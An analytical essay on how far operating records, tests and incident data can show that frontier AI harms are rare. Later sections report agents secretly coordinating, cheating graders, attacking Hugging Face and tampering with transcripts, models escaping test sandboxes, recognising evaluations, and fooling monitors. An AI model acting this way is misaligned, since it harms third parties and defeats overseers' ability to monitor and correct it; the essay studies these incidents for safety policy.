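The 3 ÷ T rule leaves out everything that engineers know about a system. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and adjusting those probabilities as evidence comes in. But the starting probabilities are hard to justify. An engineer may be fairly sure that a design is sound, but she has no basis for saying, for example, that there is a 2% chance that the rate lies between 3 and 4 in a million.

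Littlewood and Strigini suggest that good engineering practice is evidence for something simpler, the "probability of perfection", which is the chance that the system contains no fault that could ever cause the failure in question. A method called conservative Bayesian inference can work with a partial belief like this. The result is calculated with only what the engineers will vouch for and the most pessimistic assumptions about the rest.

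Suppose a company wants to claim that its control system fails dangerously less than once in 1 million hours.

1. The engineers analyse the design and decide that they are 90% sure it has no fault that could cause such a failure. They don't say how often it would fail if they are wrong.
2. The method puts the other 10% where it does the most damage to the claim, which is at a failure rate just above 1 in 1 million. If the rate were much higher, a failure would soon give it away. If it were lower, the claim would be true.
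3. The system runs for 1 million hours without a dangerous failure. A perfect system was certain to do this, while one that fails once in 1 million hours had a 37% chance.
4. The probability that the claim is true is now at least 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37), or 96%.

One million clean hours have raised the engineers' confidence from 90% to at least 96%. The next table shows how many clean hours it takes to support the same claim from different starting beliefs.

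| Initial belief that the system is perfect | Hours to be 95% sure | Hours to be 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million | 4.6 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million | 3.2 million |
| 90% | 750,000 | 2.4 million |
| 95% | None | 1.7 million |

With a 50% belief, the company needs about as many hours as the 3 ÷ T rule requires with no engineering evidence. With a 90% belief, it needs a quarter as many, but the strictest targets are still impractical to meet. For a claim of 1 in 1 billion, the engineers who were 90% sure would need about 750 million clean hours.

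The method does not protect against overconfident engineers. By the (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) formula, a 90% belief based on past projects alone would require eight similar projects that had all succeeded. One dangerous failure also reduces the 90% to zero, as it should, because it proves that the system isn't perfect. However confident Boeing's engineers had been that the battery would never vent, they would have had to abandon that belief on 7 January 2013, when one vented.

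Suppose the control system has run for its 1 million clean hours in a pilot, and the company now wants to sell it widely enough for 1 billion hours of use. Someone who knew only the pilot's results would give it about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through those hours without a dangerous failure. The engineers who started out 90% sure would give it at least a 90% chance. Almost none of their confidence comes from the pilot, because even in their worst case, a system that fails about 7 times in 1 billion hours, it had a 99% chance of passing. The decision to expand use a thousandfold therefore depends almost entirely on whether the engineers' 90% was justified.

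Developers cannot credibly claim that a frontier model is perfect with respect to most harms, since they have already seen their models deceive people and get around restrictions. The claim makes more sense for harms the model may be unable to cause. An inability argument in a safety case is in effect a claim of perfection for one type of harm, and a developer could use this method to combine that argument with the model's record of use.

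### Which AI harms a billion users would reveal

AI developers can gain far more operating experience than aircraft manufacturers. If a billion people each gave a model one task a day, it would handle a billion tasks daily, while the imaginary fleet of 1,000 airliners would take over 300 years to fly a billion hours. The rates below are invented to show what developers could learn from that much use.

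| Harm | Assumed rate | Expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerously wrong medical answer | 1 in 100,000 tasks | 10,000 a day |
| An AI agent deletes files that its user needed | 1 in 10 million tasks | 100 a day |
| An AI agent breaks into another company's computers | 1 in 10 billion tasks | 37 a year |
| A terrorist uses AI to kill thousands of people | Once in 100 years | 0.01 a year |

At these rates, a developer could measure the first two harms within days of release, as long as somebody notices them. People usually notice missing files but may not notice a wrong medical answer. A task adds to the exposure only if someone would have detected a failure. A developer could have doctors check a random sample, but they would have to check 300,000 answers and find nothing wrong to show that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. If they could recognise only half of the dangerous answers, they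 would have to check twice as many.

The break-ins are frequent enough to count over a year, but the rule's assumptions begin to fail. A billion tasks done by copies of one model are not independent trials. If someone publishes a trick for getting past the safeguards, thousands of people can use it that afternoon, so six months without a break-in may be weak evidence about the following week. The effort people have put into breaking the safeguards is a better measure of exposure. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, which by the 3 ÷ T rule supports a rate below about one per 330 hours of such effort. That result would be compatible with criminals of similar skill finding as many as 30 universal jailbreaks in 10,000 hours.

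Operating experience can't show that the terrorist attack is rare enough. More users don't help, because each year of worldwide use adds only one year to the record, however many harmless tasks the model completes. Chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If nobody has used one to kill thousands of people in that time, the rule excludes only rates above about three such attacks every four years. Showing that the risk is below Buhl and colleagues' limit of 1 in 10 million per year would take 30 million years without such an attack.

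Developers can count the steps that might lead to such an attack, such as requests for help with a weapon that get past the safeguards. These steps may be common enough to measure, and a rising count would be a good reason to restrict a model. But to calculate the risk of catastrophe from that count, developers also have to estimate what fraction of such requests lead to an attack. If that kind of attack has never happened, they have to rely on engineering judgement for the estimate.

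## Whether one model's record applies to the next

To show that a harm is rare, a system has to run for long enough, and both the system and the way people use it have to stay the same while the record builds up. Any forecast from that record assumes that future use will resemble past use in whatever causes failures. Other differences don't matter. A lorry with a good record on flat roads will do just as well in a new colour, but perhaps not in the mountains. Judging which changes matter requires knowing why lorries fail. GS Yuasa's industrial cells are an example of what can happen when nobody checks whether a change matters.

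For frontier AI, at least five things can change:

- The model. Developers retrain or replace it, and they can't read from its weights which behaviours have changed.
- Its tools and autonomy. A chatbot can give bad advice about a company's files, but an agent with access to the files can delete them.
- Its safeguards. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers about three weeks after releasing it. Companies have also protected new models more heavily than old ones: Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* gives Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as examples.
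- Its users. Fifty organisations that maintain software use a model differently from the general public, and a model can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another, as the title of *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests.
- Its attackers. They learn new tricks from each other.

Users and attackers can change while the developer leaves the model alone, so a record can go out of date without a new release.

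### "Proven in use" arguments

Engineers often argue that a component is safe enough for a new system because it has worked for years in old ones, and they call it "proven in use". *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) includes this among several similar claims that companies make when seeking approval for critical systems.

Some regulators accept a related argument, that a new system is no worse than the one it replaces. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. In the United States, the maker of a medical device can use a simplified approval process by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires any change to leave the system at least as safe as it was.

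A component can also stay the same while its surroundings change. Littlewood and colleagues cite the inertial platform, the unit that tracks a rocket's motion, which engineers reused from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5. Its software had worked well on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the software to handle. On its first flight, in 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

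### What a 10% doubt costs

Littlewood and colleagues worked out how much an old system's record can count as evidence for its replacement when engineers are fairly sure, but not certain, that the replacement is no worse. They used conservative Bayesian inference, which makes the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with what the engineers are willing to state.

Suppose a power station replaces the computer that shuts down its reactor in an emergency. The old computer failed to respond 1 time in 1,000, and the engineers are 90% sure that the new one is at least as good. They don't say how bad it would be if they are wrong, so the method assumes that it would fail every time. The expected failure rate is then:

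0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

A 10% chance that the engineers are wrong can raise the estimated failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10. Nearly all of the higher estimate comes from the case where they are wrong, as with the flawed safety arguments that Ord and colleagues studied.

Assuming that the new computer never works is absurdly pessimistic, and a single successful test would disprove it. The next table shows how the result improves with testing. It uses a slightly more cautious version of the example, in which the engineers are only 99% sure that the old computer's failure rate was below 1 in 1,000.

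| Tests the new computer passes, with no failures | Worst-case expected failure rate if engineers are 90% sure it is no worse | If they are 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 48 |
| 10 | 1 in 195 | 1 in 585 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 960 | 1 in 990 |

A thousand tests without a failure restore nearly all the confidence lost when the computer changed, because the reliability target is modest. A target that allows fewer failures would require more tests.

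Suppose an AI model causes serious harm in 1 in 10 million tasks, and its developer is 95% sure that the next version is no worse. If the developer is wrong, the rate might be 1 in 10,000. The expected rate is then about 1 in 200,000, or 50 times the old one. About 30,000 tasks without serious harm would rule out a rate as bad as 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. To rule out a rate ten times the old one, the developer would need 3 million such tasks, and someone would have to check each one for harm.

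The old record also saves less testing than one might expect. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, the engineers have a detailed estimate of the old system's failure rate, averaging about 1 in 1,000, and are 90% sure that the new system is no worse. They need 100,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate of about 1 in 8,800. If they ignored the old system and used the standard formula at 99% confidence, they would need only about 40,000 to support the same rate. The two methods measure slightly different things, and the first is deliberately pessimistic. But even engineers who are certain that the new system is no worse save less than half the testing.

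Being certain that a new version is better helps little, because an improvement can make a fault harder to find. Engineers would quickly catch a fault that made the old system fail 1 test in 10. A new version that fails 1 time in 1,000 is much better, but it has a good chance of passing several hundred tests without a failure. Littlewood and colleagues therefore warn against taking the old system's estimated reliability and just updating it with the new system's test results, because the answer will be too optimistic. The engineer writing for MIRI has a similar worry, that AI training may remove the misbehaviour that tests catch and leave the rest.

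Doubt also accumulates from release to release. If a developer is 90% sure at each release that the new version is no worse than the last, and the judgements are independent, the chance that five judgements in a row are all correct is 59%.

### How fast models change

Five releases can happen in a short time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Fable 5 came out about two months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview.

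The work that models can do is changing quickly too. The evaluator METR tracks this with the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it is now doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks.

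An old failure rate becomes misleading when tasks get longer, even if the model behaves no worse from one hour to the next. If the risk grows in proportion to task length, a rate of 1 in 1 million for one-hour tasks becomes 1 in 37,000 for 27-hour tasks. The risk could also grow faster than that. Mythos Preview's worst behaviour tended to appear in long working sessions, which a record of short tasks would not cover.

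Whether two and a half months is long enough to build a useful record depends on how common the harm is. With a billion tasks a day and the invented rates from the previous section, a model would delete files its users needed about 7,500 times and break into another company's computers seven or eight times before its successor arrived. The expected number of terrorist attacks that kill thousands of people would be 0.002. A developer could learn a lot about the deleted files and something about the break-ins, but almost nothing about the attacks.

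These numbers also hold only if somebody notices each failure immediately and understands it. The NTSB took 22 months to finish its investigation of the Boston battery fire. An AI developer releasing a new version every two and a half months would release about nine versions in that time, and the time horizon METR measures would grow roughly 70-fold at its current rate. AI companies can investigate faster, since they have transcripts and don't have to examine fire-damaged parts. But they can also miss things, as Anthropic did when it searched for break-ins by its models.

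### Why good behaviour in tests may not carry over

A developer that has no time to build a record for a new model can compare it with the old one in tests. This works only if the tests predict what happens in use.

Tests don't predict even ability very well. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on the real tasks its staff give them than on METR's original tasks, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. The author and investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' internal data to estimate the gap. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and its results are harder to check. Here the tests made the models look more capable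 than they were in practice, which would lead a developer to be too cautious. But safety tests can make a model look safer than it is, as when OpenAI's long-running model got around restrictions in a way that the company's tests had not caught.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic had already seen signs that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested, and newer models show more of these signs. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in November 2026, describes more signs than before that the model knew when it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in nearly every run of one test before release. A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested, and a model that does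 recognise a test might still behave as it otherwise would, but evaluators cannot assume so.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 tasks that it takes to be real, and never in tasks that it takes to be tests. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and the model recognises 95% of them, only 500 can reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 61% chance that none will. If the model recognised none of the tests, the chance of a clean result would be about 1 in 22,000.

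If an old model misbehaved in 20 tests and its successor in 5, the new model may be safer, or it may be better at recognising tests. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Monitoring a system in use can go wrong in a similar way. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the paper it announces, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

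Suppose two versions of a model each misbehave 100 times, and the monitors catch 80 cases with the old version but only 40 with the new one. The recorded failure rate has halved, although the new version is no safer. Anyone relying on incident data alone could not tell this decline in monitoring from an improvement in safety.

The institute's results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Some come from tests in which researchers told the models to leave things out of their written reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

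### What does carry over

A new model is rarely a completely new system. The company that built the previous model usually builds the new one with similar methods and many of the same staff, and monitors it with some of the same tools. Similar continuity helped make airliners reliable, as manufacturers changed their designs slowly and kept what they had learned. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues formally study how the record of earlier similar systems can support a claim that a new one has no dangerous faults, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*.

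A safeguard's record is most likely to apply to the next model if the safeguard is separate from the model. If the same classifier screens requests for both the old and the new model, its ability to recognise a request about nerve gas doesn't depend on which model answers. However, a more capable model may be able to give dangerous help in response to requests that look harmless, and the classifier's record doesn't cover those.

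Some failures also recur across models. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model both got around restrictions, and 凤凰网 reports that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with their own activity logs. These models came from two companies and were trained differently, so a developer should look for similar behaviour in the next one.

A record of failures is more useful for the next model than a record without them. A failure rate may not apply to a different design, as Downer argued about reactors, but an accident also shows that a certain kind of failure is possible, and engineers can test the next system for it. If the failure doesn't appear, they have lost only the effort of testing. If they wrongly assume that the next model is safe because the last one was, they may not find out until someone gets hurt.

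Measured trends also carry over to new models, at least for a while. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of more than two. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.6 between releases two and a half months apart, and a 10% error in the doubling time changes that forecast by only about 5%. Over a year, the same error could put growth anywhere from 8-fold to 13-fold.

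The larger danger is that the trend changes. METR (2026) estimated in January that the time horizon had been doubling about every 4.3 months since 2023, slower than the current figure. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) describes a sharper change in Anthropic's test scores, and the cause of that change is still uncertain. If the time horizon's growth sped up by the same factor, a forecast for the next release would be too low by a factor of about 1.5, and a forecast for the next year by a factor of 8.

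Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to tell in time whether a past trend still holds. In January 2026 she extended METR's trend and predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, although the uncertainty range was 5 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours looks close to her original prediction, but it comes from a different set of tasks.

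Even a steady trend doesn't mean that models change by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A trend in ability shows only roughly what the next model will be able to do, and there is no comparable trend for how often models cause serious harm.

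### Evidence that would justify carrying a record forward

A developer who wants to rely on an old model's record should first list what has changed and explain why each change should not make the harm in question more likely. The FAA asks the same of aircraft manufacturers, but the NTSB found no such comparison for the 787's battery.

How confident a developer can be that a new version is no worse than the last depends on what changed. Littlewood and colleagues think engineers can be very confident if they have only added a monitor or a safety check, although the addition might introduce a fault. After an ordinary bug fix, they suggest starting with 50% confidence that the system is no worse, which is conservative because a fix is more likely to help than to harm. Training a new model changes far more than a bug fix does, so a developer should not start with much confidence that the new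 model is no worse.

The best evidence would come from giving both models the same work. The developer could rerun tasks from the old model's real use on the new one, including tasks that went wrong, and then move some users to the new model with the same tools and permissions. It would add new tools later, because if it changed the model and the tools together and the failure rate rose, it wouldn't know which change was responsible.

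The developer would also have to show that it can still detect failures. One way is to plant known examples of misbehaviour in both models' transcripts and count how many the monitors find. To check whether the tests reflect how the models behave in use, the developer could compare how often minor misbehaviour occurs in tests and in monitored use. If the two rates are similar for the new model, recognising tests probably doesn't change its behaviour much, at least for minor misbehaviour.

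Finally, the developer could track how often its own predictions are right. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on their confidence that a new system was no worse than the old one, but AI companies release models often enough to do so. Before each release, a company could predict in writing that certain harms will not become more common, then check. As with the engineers' past projects, it would need to be right about a harm eight times out of eight to be 90% sure of the ninth. At one release every two and a half months, that would take 20 months, and it would work only for harms common enough to count.

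## What AI incident data contain and what they miss

A developer can check whether a harm has become more common only if people notice and record it. Most public records of AI incidents start with a news story.

The best-known collection, the AI Incident Database, holds more than 2,000 reports. Anyone can submit one, usually a link to an article, and editors decide whether to publish it and which incident it belongs to. Ten articles about one fraud make ten reports but only one incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes two other prominent databases that also rely on the public to submit cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software instead of volunteers to scan the world's news and group stories about the same event. It finds only what journalists have written about.

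Incident counts can rise while the harm falls. Suppose criminals use AI in 10,000 frauds one year and newspapers cover 1 in 100 of them, which gives 100 entries. The next year there are 8,000 frauds, but newspapers are more interested in the subject and cover 1 in 50, which gives 160. The count has risen by 60% even though there were 20% fewer frauds. Even a perfect count wouldn't give the rate of incidents per task, because companies seldom publish how many tasks their models handle.

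Wei and Heim also find that the databases often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents. Companies and governments contribute little, and some developers give users no way to report harm. The databases also contain little about near misses or what models do before release. The lack of pre-release data became hard to ignore in 2026, when the most informative incidents happened during companies' own tests.

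### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others. Some of the exercises were unintentionally impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents, many of them stuck on impossible exercises, discovered a way to communicate with each other. Within a week they sent more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat the program that would mark their work. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the marking worked, and they went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 hostile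 actions in its logs, spanning four and a half days. The attack began on 11 July and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July.

Two of the investigators worked for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much text to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

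They also admit, unusually, that they worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Any investigator who needs a company's invitation will have the same problem.

Transcripts are the closest thing AI has to a flight recorder, but agents had tampered with about 7% of those the investigators evaluated. All the tampering they saw was small in scale, but it means that a system under investigation can alter the record of the incident.

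OpenAI also published its own technical report. The investigators' remit did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes, so their report is not evidence of whether those fixes will work.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found the three break-ins it announced on 30 July. In each case, a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests, had left an internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the model there was none.

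In the worst of the three incidents, by Anthropic's account, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour before it was removed. In the third, an internal prototype stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

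In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found the fourth case, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's later *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real site. Some happened on US government websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that one model sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department because the practice form it was meant to use had failed to load. None of the applications went any further. Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

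It often took Anthropic months to notice:

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Anthropic made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January | August | 9 September |
| The earliest of the break-ins announced in July | April | 24 July | 30 July |
| The false tip to the police | July | Late September | 9 October |

Other companies were slow to disclose incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics site, and then wrote to a general inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to confirm publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked.

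Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had mostly checked its tests by reading a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also moved its riskiest hacking tests to more strongly isolated environments. Outside testers now have to commit to checking that the environment is sealed and to telling the model plainly what it may not touch. They should also confirm that each exercise can be solved, a check that might have helped OpenAI too. The incident data are useful here because two companies with different models ran into related problems, and a third can now avoid them.

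### One set of events, several rates

Unusually, Anthropic has published denominators, so we can try to calculate a rate. The three break-ins announced in July involved 6 runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. With the fourth case and the wider search, the figure becomes 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which a break-in was never likely, not because the models became that much safer between July and September.

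The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the limits of the test that affected real people and organisations. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

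The AISI figure is the most useful of the three for understanding how Mythos 5 behaves with a hacking task, an open connection and no safeguards. None of the figures applies to a member of the public using a released model with its safeguards on. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and its tests suggest that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three main break-ins. Anthropic may well be right, but this is engineering judgement about new conditions, and the incidents can't confirm it.

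The dates when these cases became public are also misleading, because they mostly reflect when companies began to look. A plot by those dates would show a wave of break-ins starting in July 2026, but some of the break-ins happened in January and April.

### What a near miss can show

For the companies whose systems the models entered, these events were real harms. As evidence about a catastrophe, they are near misses.

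One event is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. OpenAI had assumed that its agents could not communicate, and Anthropic had assumed that its tests had no route to the internet. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes more generally that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Anthropic also admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. A safety case that relied on any of these assumptions would need to be rewritten, no matter how many tests had gone well.

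Getting from there to the probability of a catastrophe takes another step:

catastrophes per year = near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

Suppose there are ten break-ins a year. If 1 in 1,000 break-ins would lead to a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe is about 1% a year. If 1 in a million would, the risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. Observing ten break-ins without a catastrophe rules out only fractions above 26%, with 95% confidence. Better reporting would establish how many break-ins occur, but the fraction that would lead to catastrophe would still have to come from experts, whose estimates differ by far more than a factor of ten.

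A near miss is the strongest evidence that a disaster could happen when both would have the same cause and only luck separates them. A 737 MAX nearly crashed in Indonesia with an extra pilot aboard. The next day the same fault occurred without that pilot, and the plane crashed. Similarly, if an open connection had led a Claude model to a hospital's computers instead of a small company's database, the same reckless behavior might have hurt patients. It is reasonable to expect more such incidents, some of them worse, wherever isolation fails and the models behave as these did.

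Incident data are much weaker evidence when the disaster would have a different cause. A hundred accidental break-ins reveal very little about whether a terrorist could use a model to make a virus. They also don't show that a model would try to seize power, which would require goals that Anthropic found no sign of. Its models kept to the exercise they had been given, worked alone and didn't hide what they had done. OpenAI's agents coordinated and tampered with their transcripts, which is closer to the scenarios people fear most, but they too seem to have been trying only to get a passing mark.

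People also disagree about what a near miss means, even after everyone has seen the evidence. In July, Anthropic called its three cases closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. Six weeks later, it had changed its view, and it now thinks the models tended to explain away signs that their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly. Its earlier judgement had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

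In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. That is plausible because monitors can miss such incidents. When Anthropic tried some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the break-in because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing in it was real. If later models are more persuasive or better at hiding what they do, people will record fewer near misses as the danger grows.

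### Which incidents companies must report

Reporting laws exist, but legislators wrote them with visible disasters in mind. This was the position in early December 2026:

| Jurisdiction | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | "Critical safety incidents", narrowly defined | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York (RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315), from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
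| European Union (AI Act) | "Serious incidents", such as death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property | Without undue delay |
| US federal government | No law clearly requires reports of break-ins by AI agents | None in law |

About 700 agents broke into Hugging Face. California officials said that the attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The developer therefore had no duty to report the attack to California, where it is based. Fischer and Presta think that no break-in so far has clearly met the definition that California, New York and Illinois share in their reporting rules.

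In Europe, OpenAI did report the attack, but the EU's AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It isn't clear that the law required OpenAI to report at all, since nobody died and no power station stopped. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three US federal agencies then published voluntary guidance, which Hoefer summarises. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions to do so, takes significant actions that undermine the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that falls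 short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable risk of one.

These definitions are much better than the ones in the state laws. The Hugging Face attack fits them easily, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications do too. But the American rules that companies must follow leave such cases out, and the rules that include them are voluntary.

### How aviation does it

American aviation gives the jobs of learning from mistakes and punishing them to different agencies. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report their own mistakes and close calls to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA, which can penalise them, funds the system, but NASA runs it and has no power to penalise anyone. NASA keeps reporters' names secret, and reporters get some protection from penalties. Wei and Heim call the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting. Across nine industries, they found that reporting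 systems rarely both collect candid reports and hold people responsible, because fear of a fine stops people from reporting.

The NTSB investigates aviation accidents. It is independent of the FAA and has no power to regulate. Airlines must notify it of accidents, and it can demand evidence. Manufacturers take part in its investigations, partly to get access to the information, but they don't decide what it can ask. The NTSB took 22 months to investigate the Boston battery fire. By contrast, METR's investigators spent six days looking at what OpenAI agreed to show them.

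Aviation's system also has gaps. For example, the NTSB apparently didn't investigate a 787 battery failure on the way into Paris. Voluntary reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many close calls go unreported. They are good for discovering what can go wrong, which is what AI developers need most from them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a proper AI investigation would establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, with a narrower report first to give the public the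 basic facts.

### Proposals, and what they would cost

GovAI proposes handling AI incidents more as aviation does. Mandatory reporting would cover near misses and incidents during training, testing or internal use, which would include nearly every case described here. Serious incidents would get an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to tell whose agent did what, and plan repairs, with follow-up to check on them. Lessons would be shared with the whole industry.

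The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts more trust in companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) supports California's general approach, in which developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks. It argues that a law should first produce evidence, because rules written too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave people exposed. The aim is sensible, but California's law missed the Hugging Face attack and has so far produced less evidence than it should. The report itself says that California needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

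Fischer and Presta, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), say more bluntly that companies now decide how, when and what to report. The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University thinks the laws also have the wrong scope. New York's law applies to models that took a lot of money and computing power to train. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, would also consider how much an agent can do on its own, which tools it has and where people use it. They point out that a developer who publishes a model's weights can't see what happens to the model afterwards, so the businesses that build on it and run it should report too. They also want common standards for incident reports and cheaper ways to file them.

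Reporting near misses could be a considerable burden. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts in Anthropic's largest search. If 1 in 1,000 of those had met a legal definition of a near miss, Anthropic would have had to write 9,200 reports and an agency would have had to read them. A workable rule would need to distinguish a model that probes the edge of its test environment from one that gets out. It might require brief monthly totals of probes and a full report on each escape.

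Confidentiality is also a fair concern. Anthropic did not name the organisations in its October report, partly because naming them might have exposed weaknesses in their systems. Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities privately, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of its use unclear. Such an agreement may help its members, but it doesn't help a regulator, or a hospital deciding whether to give an agent access to its computers.

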